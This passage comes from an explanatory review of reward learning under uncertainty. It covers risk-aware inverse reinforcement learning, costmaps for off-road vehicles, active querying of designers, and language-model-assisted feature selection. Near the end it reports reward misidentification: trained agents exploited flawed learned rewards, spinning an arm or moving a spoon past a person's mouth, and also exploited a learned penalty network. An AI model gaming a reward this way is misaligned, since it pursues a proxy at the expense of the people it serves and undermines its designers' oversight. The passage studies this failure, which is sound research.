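where p(k) is the posterior probability of value k. H is 0 if the learner is certain of the weight and 1 if all four values are equally likely. If H is at least 1 − ε, the terrain gets the lowest allowed weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its posterior mean. Ellis and colleagues set ε (epsilon) at 0.01, so the threshold was 0.99. The robot ends up with a single reward function before deployment, which takes less computation than planning with many weight vectors on the move.

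They tried this with a nearly uniform prior and with a Dirichlet prior, which let them build in a preference between terrains. For comparison, they trained a robot with ordinary maximum-entropy learning.

| Learner | Grass weight | Mud weight | Asphalt weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | −0.304 | 0.000 | 0.567 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.258 | −0.687 | 1.000 |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 1.000 |

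The mud count was always zero in both the demonstrations and the predictions, so maximum-entropy learning left mud's weight at its initial value of 0. Grass had a negative weight because the demonstrator avoided it. The robot therefore preferred mud, which it had never encountered, to grass.

Each robot made five runs in each of three test scenarios. Ellis and colleagues measured risk as the share of time the robot spent in mud.

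| Average share of time in mud | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 31.2% | 17.2% | 89.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 20.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |

| Average path length | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 327.0 | 267.2 | 465.0 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 335.8 | 436.0 | 454.6 |
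| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | 343.4 | 431.0 | 492.6 |

Unlike Lavaland, this experiment recorded how avoiding the hazard affected path length. In scenario 2, the robot with the uniform prior travelled 436 units to avoid a terrain that the maximum-entropy robot was in for about a sixth of the time. This was 63% further than the maximum-entropy robot's 267 units. In scenario 3, the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and took a slightly shorter path than the maximum-entropy robot.

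The differences in risk between the Dirichlet and maximum-entropy robots were highly significant in all three scenarios. But the five runs in each scenario had the same start and goal, and differed mainly because of errors in mapping. The significance tests therefore show that each result was repeatable in its scenario, but three scenarios provide little evidence about other maps.

### Why the robot avoided the mud

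Ellis and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that high uncertainty caused the low mud weights. Mud's entropy was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the Dirichlet prior, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the rule that assigns the lowest weight never applied. Mud got its posterior mean in both cases. A planner that ignored risk would have used the same weights and driven the same routes.

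With the uniform prior, most of mud's −0.687 comes from the list of allowed values. Those values are −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5, so an unknown terrain starts at −0.5. If the values had run from −2 to 2, the average would have been 0, the same as the weight that maximum-entropy learning left on mud.

The rest probably comes from the prior, which excludes weight vectors that treat all three terrains equally. The demonstrations made the learner practically certain that asphalt was worth +1, so grass and mud couldn't both be worth +1. If the remaining 15 combinations had been equally likely, mud's mean would have been −0.6 and its entropy 0.995, high enough to trigger the rule. But the demonstrations also changed the probabilities for grass, and the exclusion passed part of that change on to mud, which made the learner slightly more confident about mud even though the map had none. A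 distribution with about 28% each on −2, −1 and 0 and 16% on +1 matches the reported mean and entropy.

The grass weight is also odd. By the same calculation, its mean would have been −0.6 without any evidence about grass, yet it ended up at −0.258 after demonstrations by a driver who avoided grass. Ellis and colleagues say that the earlier method they build on gives higher rewards to terrain that the demonstrator visits more often. If their learner does the same, a few brief crossings may have raised the weight. A learner that compared the driver's route with grassier alternatives should have lowered it.

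The threshold would have been hard to set. Grass had an entropy of 0.974 and mud 0.981, so the rule would have singled out mud only with a threshold between those values. Ellis and colleagues note that with ε at 0.05, both terrains would have received −2. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud. Entropy is a poor way to separate an avoided terrain from an absent one when the demonstrations leave the weights of both so uncertain.

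Switching to the Dirichlet prior lowered the share of time the robot spent in mud in scenario 1 from 20.9% to 6.2%. The demonstrations and planning rule stayed the same, so the improvement came from what the designers put into the prior. It also helped that the robot had a feature for mud before it had ever seen any, and that the simulator gave it the exact terrain at every location. Ellis and colleagues suggest learning features from raw sensor data as future work.

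### Costmaps for real vehicles

An off-road vehicle plans with a *costmap*, a grid of the ground around it in which each cell has a cost. The cost acts as a negative reward. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) learned costmaps from about an hour of human driving and tested them on a full-sized all-terrain vehicle.

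The vehicle's laser scanner supplied twelve features for each cell, such as slope, roughness and the height of whatever stands on the ground. An ensemble of 16 neural networks turned these features into 16 predicted costs, which Triest and colleagues combined into one cost per cell using CVaR. The cautious setting averaged the highest 10% of the predictions, the neutral setting averaged all of them, and the bold setting averaged the lowest 10%. Ten percent of 16 networks is 1.6, so the cautious and bold settings each depended on very few networks.

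They drove a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with each setting and with a baseline that treated anything tall as an obstacle. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or had missed a waypoint.

| Costmap | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, cheapest 10% | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
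| Learned, mean | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, costliest 10% | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

Learning the costs seems to have helped. The cautious setting didn't reduce the number of interventions, though a difference between three and four is too small to show anything either way. With that setting, the vehicle was slower, drove further, and went around patches of grass about 25 centimetres high that it drove over with the baseline and some of the other learned costmaps. With the bold setting, it pushed through taller grass. Triest and colleagues leave open how to choose the setting, which they expect to depend on speed, surroundings and the operator's preferences.

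This evidence comes from real hardware, but it concerns terrain that was in the training data. The training drives included pushing through tall grass and bushes and going down steep gravel slopes. The networks' predictions for grass differed because grass is hard to judge, not because it was missing from training.

An ensemble can also miss uncertainty about features that were absent from training. When Triest and colleagues built one from linear models, its costmaps hardly changed with the CVaR setting, probably because all the features varied during training and the models learned similar weights. But linear models can also agree without evidence. If 16 maximum-entropy learners all started with a weight of 0 on mud and trained on drives without it, they would all finish at 0, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about mud. When the training data don't determine a weight or combination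 of weights, the ensemble's spread there comes from how its members were initialised, so the designer is choosing a prior, perhaps without realising it.

BROIL applies CVaR to the return of a whole policy, but Triest and colleagues apply it to each cell separately. One network can therefore set the penalty for a slope and another the penalty for the grass beyond it, even if no single network gives both a high penalty.

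A more recent system, *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), also accounts for ground that the sensors can't see. It trains one network to fill in missing parts of the map and to predict costs and safe speeds, along with their uncertainty. In hardware experiments, combining the filled-in map with risk estimates led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving, but these figures don't measure how much the risk estimates contributed on their own. Much of the uncertainty is also about what the ground is like, rather than how bad a known kind of ground is.

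TravSUITE builds caution about unfamiliar ground into its speed predictions. The network learns the expert's speed for cells the expert drove over, and a safe speed of zero for a small sample of the cells the expert did not drive over. This makes the default pessimistic, much as a prior would. The method doesn't distinguish ground the expert avoided from ground that was not on the way.

### How much caution gains

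To measure the value of caution itself, an experiment has to keep the posterior fixed and change only the planning rule. Bajgar and colleagues did this in August 2026 with their variational method, QVIRL.

In the example with one unknown tile, subtracting two standard deviations made the agent go around the tile. Subtracting slightly more than one would have been enough, since each lowers the value of crossing by about 2.65 and crossing started only 2.8 ahead. The single demonstration is consistent with both crossing and going around, and the example doesn't include the tile's true value, so we can't tell which choice was right.

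The larger test used 100 random eight-by-eight grids, each with its own reward for every square. The learner saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each, which left at least 39 of the 64 squares unvisited. Bajgar and colleagues then planned for either the mean return or the CVaR of the worst 10%, using three approximations of the posterior: their own, the older variational method (AVRIL), and ValueWalk, which served as the reference.

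| Posterior | Planning rule | Return under the true reward | Mean return over the reference posterior | Worst-10% return over the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

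On this scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. (Returns over the posterior can exceed 100 because some of the other rewards in it are more generous.)

With QVIRL's posterior, planning for the worst 10% raised the return in those cases from 49.0 to 49.7, an increase far smaller than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8. It also lowered the mean return over the posterior by almost 17 points and the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. With ValueWalk's more accurate posterior, planning for the worst 10% raised the return in those cases by 2.2 points and made almost no difference to the true return. Every method was tested on the same 100 grids, so a grid-by-grid comparison might detect smaller effects, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report one.

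Caution can help only a little in these grids. The true rewards came from the same Gaussian distribution that the learner used as its prior, and planning with the mean is hardest to beat when the prior is right. The distribution also has no long tail of disasters, unlike the costs in the factory example. Its mean is −1, so even a planner that ignores risk has a mild reason to avoid unknown squares. The small gain here shows that a CVaR planner won't necessarily do noticeably better just because many rewards are unknown, but the gain could still be large with a hazard like lava.

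The worst-10% measure also depends on the learner's beliefs about the reward, which may be far from the truth. A policy that is optimal under the true reward would score −4.1, well below every cautious policy in the table, because it crosses squares that are good but that the learner has no evidence about. This is an example of the pot-of-gold objection.

### Accurate posteriors

The choice of posterior mattered much more than the choice of rule. With mean planning, replacing AVRIL's posterior with ValueWalk's raised the true return by almost 98 points. Caution did help AVRIL a great deal, from −22.2 to 36.7, but the cautious agent still got less than half the return of an agent that planned for the mean with an accurate posterior. (The comparison may be hard on AVRIL, whose designers take its policy from a separate estimate of how good each action is, and not from its posterior over rewards.)

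AVRIL's 90% intervals had only 52% coverage. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the way AVRIL ties the rewards to a single best estimate of the long-run value of each action. Many different sets of values could explain the demonstrations, and using only one of them removes most of the uncertainty about the rewards. How much it removes depends on a setting that controls how tightly the rewards are tied to the estimate. On a grid of nine squares, raising this setting from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation of the reward to below 0.001 in eight of them, while lowering it to 0.1 returned the posterior almost to the prior. A planner that is cautious when rewards are uncertain would therefore take almost no precautions at 0.5 and would ignore most of the evidence from the demonstrations at 0.1.

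Intervals with accurate coverage don't guarantee good cautious plans either. QVIRL's coverage was almost exactly right, but its cautious policy scored 49.7 in the worst 10%, against 62.1 for ValueWalk's. Coverage tests each square separately, while the CVaR of a return depends on whether several squares on a path are likely to be bad together, and on the tail beyond the interval. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap as a sign that QVIRL is less accurate in the tails than at the mean.

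The spread of the posterior also depends on how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. When Bajgar and colleagues deliberately gave QVIRL the wrong β, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability generally did less harm than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, an underestimate did better than the correct value. Nine years earlier, Brown and Niekum's bounds had also failed when their learner overestimated the reliability of a demonstrator who sometimes moved at random.

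## Experiments that add information from people or language models

A cautious planner can keep a robot out of lava, but it doesn't teach the robot how bad lava is. To learn that, the robot needs new evidence, either from a person or from a language model that predicts what a person would want. This evidence helps only if it distinguishes between reward functions that the old evidence could not, so a method's usefulness depends mainly on which features it allows to vary.

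### A separate reward for each environment

When a designer adjusts one reward function to suit several training environments, a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, made an early attempt to ease this by letting the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. They treat every proxy as independent evidence about the same true weights:

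P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ is the i-th environment. Each factor comes from inverse reward design, so it is high when the behaviour that w̃ᵢ produces in Mᵢ earns a high reward under w.

Multiplying these factors gives a different result from averaging the proxies. Suppose only one of five environments contains lava, and the designer gives lava a weight of −10 there and leaves it at 0 in the other four. The average weight is −2. In the product, the four zeros have no effect, because the lava weight doesn't change the robot's behaviour where there is no lava.

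A direction now stays undetermined only if it is undetermined in every environment. The method therefore helps when a feature is missing from only some environments or when two features move together in only some of them, but not when a feature is missing from all of them.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. Thirty people used sliders to set reward weights for a robot in five grid worlds, and another 60 did so for a robot arm that had to avoid a vase and a person. Everyone tried both the separate and the joint process. To give them all the same goal, the researchers showed them the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked for a reward that reproduced it. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the reward a robot loses compared with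 the best possible behaviour. The robot planned with the posterior mean, so none of this improvement came from caution.

Some of the advantage of separate design could have come from the Bayesian inference, which joint design normally lacks. Ratner and colleagues therefore also ran the inference on the jointly designed rewards. This lowered the regret from joint design, but separate design still did significantly better. The likelihood depends only on the behaviour each proxy produces, so the two posteriors would have been identical if people had got all five paths right under both processes. The remaining advantage must come mostly from people getting more of the paths right when they worked on one environment at a time.

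In a follow-up with five kinds of terrain, separate design was better than joint design when each environment contained three or four of them, and about equal when each contained two or all five. With all five present, the designer has to weigh every kind of terrain against the others even when designing separately. Another follow-up compared environments by how many rewards produce the right path. Regret in new environments was lower when few rewards produced it, because a designer who found one of them had ruled out most other rewards.

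### Choosing between imperfect rewards

A finished reward function mainly shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) also wanted to know how the designer ranks the other behaviours. Their program repeatedly offers a small set of candidate reward functions, all of which may be poor, and the designer picks the one that would lead to the best behaviour.

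Their example is an assistant that buys plane tickets for Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (overnight) flight. In training, she adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot about red-eyes. The program then offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would lead the assistant to buy a $6 red-eye ticket, and the other would lead it to buy an $8 daytime ticket. She wants neither ticket, but when she prefers the $8 one, the program learns that she dislikes red-eyes.

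The program chooses the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, measured here in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the designer's answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the program were given the true weights.

On the small map, suppose the program offers the designer a choice between grass weights of −3 and −1, and assigns each a 50% probability of being the true one. As in the earlier example, the designer picks −3 about 97% of the time if it is the true weight and 15% of the time if it isn't. The answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits, of which 0.41 would remain if the true weight were known, so the gain is 0.58 bits. Now suppose the two candidates differ only in their weight on lava, and the map has none. Both produce the same driving, so the designer picks at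 random. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, all of which would remain, so the gain is zero. A program that selected questions only by the entropy of the answer would therefore choose the lava question over the grass question.

A similar mistake can prevent learning altogether. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests an older rule that requests demonstrations from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The test grid has a jail square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choice stays unpredictable, and the rule requested every demonstration from the jail. Two rules based on information gain led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

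Mindermann and colleagues tested their method with simulated designers. In one task the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other it moved around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even small, randomly chosen sets of candidate rewards led to lower regret in new environments than standard inverse reward design. Sets chosen for information gain did substantially better than random ones. The method also worked when the true reward depended on products of features, although the candidate rewards were all linear.

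These questions vary the behaviour that the designer compares, while the environment stays the same. They can separate features that happen to go together in the best behaviour, such as low price and few layovers, but not features that are perfectly correlated in that environment. They also can't reveal the weight of a constant feature. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this limitation with Lavaland, but their flight task did not test it because every feature varied independently.

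### Asking after deployment

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, moved the questions to the environments a robot encounters in use. The robot collects these environments into a batch, then picks the set of candidate rewards with the largest expected information gain across the batch. A person chooses the best candidate for each environment separately, and the robot updates its posterior and carries it over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, either by optimizing for the worst case or by penalizing variance.

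A batch can now contain maps with and without lava, so the presence of lava can vary. The method can therefore help with both constant and correlated features, but only after the robot has encountered the new situation. When the robot first encounters lava, it still relies on the prior and the cautious planner for protection.

In one simulation, Liampas switched on new features with each of six batches. Each batch had five environments with two questions per environment, making 60 answers in total. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Early on, the cautious plans had about half the reward variance of the risk-neutral plans, but they earned much less reward. Sometimes the robot stayed near its starting square because everything else was too uncertain, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

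The figure of 40 answers is suspiciously good, because it corresponds to the end of the fourth batch, before the features reserved for the last two batches had appeared. This is probably because the program chooses from a fixed list of complete reward functions that includes the true one. Answers about familiar features can eliminate every other function on the list, and the one that remains includes weights for features the robot has never seen. In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments the list had a million entries, and 20 bits of information are enough to pick one out of a million. Real people's preferences don't come from a list, so this shortcut wouldn't be available. The answers were also simulated by a program that knew the true reward.

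### Asking about neglected features

People who demonstrate a task often neglect something they care about, because it is hard to attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to detect which features a person neglected and ask about those. Their model has a separate β for each feature:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. The formula contains βᵢ and wᵢ only as a product, so the demonstrations can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (wᵢ = 0) or wasn't thinking about it (βᵢ = 0).

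The robot first calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. If a person carefully controls the distance to the laptop, it should be similar every time, and if they neglect it, it should vary. What counts as a large variance differs between features. To calibrate this, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when they ignore it. The robot can then calculate the probability that a given set S of features was neglected:

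P(S | variances) ∝ P(S) × Π P(varianceᵢ | neglected or attended)

The prior P(S) comes from a language model's judgement of which features matter for the task. The robot takes the most probable set and tells the person which features are in it, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. It then asks for new demonstrations that focus on those features. When it fits the weights, it uses a high β for the features the person presumably attended to in each group of demonstrations and a low β for the others.

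Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, with features for how upright the cup was and for its distances to a laptop, a person and the table. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. The robot recovered the reward faster than robots that asked about random features, and almost as fast as one that had been told which features were neglected. The advantage was smaller when the neglected feature was distance to the table, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on that one too. The simulated people followed the same model of attention that was used in the calibration, which makes neglect easier to detect than it would be in real people.

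In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people guided the arm by hand under three conditions. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the paths the robot would choose, as a share of the range of true reward across all test paths.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
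| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The explanation always named the right feature, so this part of the work tested the request, not the detection. Only the explanation led to an improvement of about 2% of the range. People who watched the robot's path often misidentified what was wrong with it.

How the robot used the new demonstrations mattered more than the demonstrations themselves. When Merker and colleagues fitted the same demonstrations from the explanation condition with equal weighting, the change was −0.017 instead of +0.021. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation still matters because without it there is no good reason to assume that a person was focusing on the laptop.

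The request was also ambiguous. Some people showed a safe working distance, and others kept the arm as far away as possible. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation of participants' average scores on that feature rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation, while the overall average barely changed.

### When a feature could not have varied

Merker and colleagues list features that remain constant in training among the causes of the problem they want to solve. Yet their robot treats low variance in a feature as a sign that the demonstrator is controlling it carefully, and a feature that the environment holds fixed has no variance at all. The calibration doesn't correct for this because it only covers demonstrators who attend to a feature and demonstrators who ignore it, both in a workspace where the feature can vary.

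Merker and colleagues fit chi-squared distributions to the simulated variances. Suppose a feature's variance is normally four times as large when people ignore it as when they attend to it. With ten demonstrations and the usual nine degrees of freedom, the likelihood ratio in favour of attention approaches 4^4.5, or 512 to 1, as the observed variance approaches zero. Unless the language model's prior strongly favours inattention, the robot infers that the person controlled the feature carefully and doesn't ask about it.

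One repair would be to run the calibration in the same environment as the demonstrations. A fixed feature would then have zero variance whether or not the simulated demonstrator attended to it, so the variance couldn't distinguish the two cases and the result would depend on the prior. The learner has to know what else the person could have done, as it does when telling avoided features from absent ones. Even if the robot then asked, more demonstrations wouldn't help until someone changed the room.

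Correlated features can cause a similar mistake, because the calculation treats their variances as independent, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often wrong. Suppose the laptop sits next to the person, and the robot's distances to them have a correlation of 0.9. If both distances are normally distributed, a demonstrator who holds the distance to the person constant also cuts the variance of the laptop distance to 19% of its usual value, even while ignoring the laptop. If the robot does ask about the laptop, the answer helps only if some path can change one distance without changing the other to match. The method can therefore break correlations caused by a demonstrator's habits, but not those caused by the layout of the room.

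### Language models that judge relevance

Instead of asking for more demonstrations, a robot can use an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" to narrow down what the existing ones mean. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give a language model the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers that make up the robot's view of the scene. The language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). A neural network then learns the reward from demonstrations, with an extra penalty if its output changes when random noise is added to an irrelevant number:

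loss = demonstration loss + λ × Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so if the reward were linear, changing an irrelevant feature would shift the reward by half the size of its weight on average. Penalising that shift would have the same effect as a prior that concentrates the weight around zero.

The environment doesn't vary any more than before, so any weights the demonstrations leave undetermined depend on the language model's judgement. Suppose two features always moved together in training and their weights must add up to −3. If the language model marks the second as irrelevant, the penalty favours weights of −3 and 0. If it wrongly marks the first as irrelevant, the penalty favours 0 and −3, which fits the demonstrations equally well. If it marks both as relevant, the division of the −3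 between them stays undetermined. With a constant feature, the penalty can push an irrelevant weight to zero but can't supply a value for a relevant one, so the robot still lacks a lava weight even if the language model correctly marks lava as relevant.

When features varied separately in training, the demonstrations can partly correct for a wrong mask. Hwang and colleagues compared their penalty with a stricter version that deletes the numbers marked as irrelevant from the input, so the network can't use a number that was masked by mistake. With masks from the language model, the stricter version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty still matched or beat a baseline that received the instruction but no mask. That baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance.

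The quality of the masks depended on the instruction. When an instruction was ambiguous, such as "Stay away", a second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person meant.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by a language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the language model marked. When precision is low, misleading features remain among those marked relevant. When recall is low, the method penalises features that the person cares about, which is usually the more dangerous error. The clarified instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward using the most accurate of five rounds of clarification,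 so the reward-training results show the method under favourable conditions.

They also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm. Compared with the baseline without masks, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with the language model's masks. The language model's mistakes thus made regret about 36% higher than it was with perfect masks.

### Matching new objects to familiar ones

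A mask can only cover features the robot already has. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also handles objects that were absent from training, using a language model. The model first compares trajectories a person prefers with ones they don't, and writes down the person's likely intent, such as packing art supplies. In deployment, it matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role, or labels it a distractor. If the person packed a paintbrush in training, the robot can score modelling clay as though it were a paintbrush.

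This method gives a feature that was absent in training the same weight as a familiar feature. It can also choose between explanations that were perfectly correlated in training. A person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop might dislike cups near laptops in particular, or liquids near anything that water could damage. The demonstrations fit both explanations, and the language model picks the more plausible one.

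Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They compared it with matching by image similarity, matching by the similarity of text descriptions, and the same language model without an inferred intent. They measured how often the resulting reward picked the better of two trajectories. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% in carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching by image similarity tended to confuse a broomstick with a paintbrush, and matching by text similarity tended to confuse it with a toothbrush.

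The robot has no way to detect a wrong match. Amin and colleagues use the most common result of ten attempts, which removes random errors but not consistent ones, and they note that the system can't yet express uncertainty or decline to answer. They prove a limit on how much matching can change the learned reward, which depends on how dissimilar the matched objects are. But in their implementation similarity is either 0 or 1, so any match the language model accepts counts as perfect. The limit is also measured from the reward the robot would have given the new object without matching. Amin and colleagues point out that this reward may be arbitrary, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee that the robot does what the person wants.

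In their tasks, a mistake means packing a toothbrush or leaving the clay behind. Lava is harder, because it has no equivalent in training. On the small map with one lava square on the detour, and grass at −3, the robot would compare these returns:

| How the robot treats lava | Lava weight | Detour over lava | Straight across the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a distractor worth nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
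| As a kind of grass | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| As the person would want | −100 | −95 | 0 |

Copying the weight for grass to lava is sensible because grass is the only terrain the person avoided, but the robot still drives over the lava. Copying a weight works when the new object is about as good or bad as a familiar one, but nothing in training was as bad as lava.

### Someone has to supply the lava

Many active learning methods, including those that use QVIRL, choose where a demonstration should start. This can help if the environment already contains the feature and the start gives the demonstrator a choice about it. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of starting squares from which every route crosses blue terrain. Another demonstration from one of these squares reveals nothing about the blue terrain, because the demonstrator can't avoid it.

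A learner can also choose the environment itself. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it select the environment in which its best available plan has the highest expected regret:

max over environments of [ min over plans of E_w[regret] ]

In the earlier example, where the lava weight could be −5, 0 or +5, crossing the lava is the plan with the lowest expected regret. It loses 1 point in one case out of three, for an expected regret of 0.33. On a map without lava, uncertainty about the lava weight causes no regret, so the learner would request a demonstration on the map with lava.

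Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with mazes that contain three goals and several lava squares. After three demonstrations in mazes the learner had chosen, it had located all the goals and most of the lava. In a single fixed maze, the expert would have kept going to the nearest goal, and the learner would never have found the others. Varying the environment in this way can help with both constant and correlated features. If the expected regret is zero in every available environment, planning with the posterior mean is optimal in all of them, but this guarantee does not cover other environments.

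He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply the same idea to designers. Their program looks for the driving situations that would reveal the most about the true reward, which tend to be ones where the current proxy fails. The designer then revises the proxy. In tests with simulated designers, this improved a simulated car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. He and Dragan warn that the method works best when the situations available in development include everything the car will meet in use.

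A program that builds maps only from dirt, grass and targets will never propose one with lava. A robot could instead ask Alice directly how bad lava is, or a language model could suggest lava as something to ask about, though none of these experiments tested that. In either case, someone or something must first think of lava, which Alice failed to do.

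## Experiments with neural reward models and trained agents

In most of the experiments so far, a person chose the robot's features, such as a lava count or the distance to a laptop. A neural reward model instead learns its own features from raw input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of an answer. Nobody has to think of the features in advance, but the undetermined directions become much harder to list. In a linear reward, these directions are changes to a few weights, but in a neural network they include every other function that ranks the training trajectories the same way, and a large network can represent an enormous number of them.

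Training produces one of these functions, and is more likely to produce some than others. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes unstable reward models to neural networks' general tendency to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels but aren't what people care about.

This can happen even with a linear reward. Suppose every training comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. The boxes differ by 1 in size and by 3 in redness, because the camera registers colour more strongly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps proportional to these differences. If both weights start at 0, redness always has three times the weight of size and contributes nine times as much to the difference in reward. The learner therefore prefers a small red box to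 a large blue one. The comparisons leave the weights undetermined along the direction (3, −1), and training never moves them along it, so the learner's choice depends on the starting weights and the scale of the inputs. In a deep network, the scales of the internal features also change during training, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from preferences. It used three simulated tasks, in which an arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward compared pairs of trajectories, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. A robot then trained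 on the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has a low test error but an agent that maximises it does badly under the true reward. In all three tasks, the badly behaved robot scored higher under the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so the fault was in the reward and not in the robot's training.

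In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This error hardly mattered on the training trajectories, where speeds were modest, but the spinning robot moved so much faster that the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward. Removing the joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically.

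Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the network learned the wrong reward from a relevant input. In nearly all training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Its distance to the mouth and the signed difference between their positions therefore shrank together, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference. Once the spoon passes the mouth, this difference becomes negative and keeps decreasing, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A designer who had listed "distance to the mouth" as a feature would have ruled this out.

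The scratching task also shows how much a hand-written feature can help. The network had all the information it needed to recognise a successful scratch, but it failed even when the researchers gave it more data, made it larger and removed irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once they added an input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch.

Test accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour throughout. When the simulated person sometimes made mistakes, accuracy stayed high while behaviour got much worse. One set of rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data, so, like the held-out taxi trips, they could not reveal errors that appear only in other situations. The rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those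 learned without noise on the training trajectories, but further from it on the states the trained robots went on to visit.

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the robot for entering unfamiliar states, but performance got worse because the penalty came from another learned network, which the robot could also exploit. They suspect that other versions of the penalty could still work.

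### Different goals from the same kind of data

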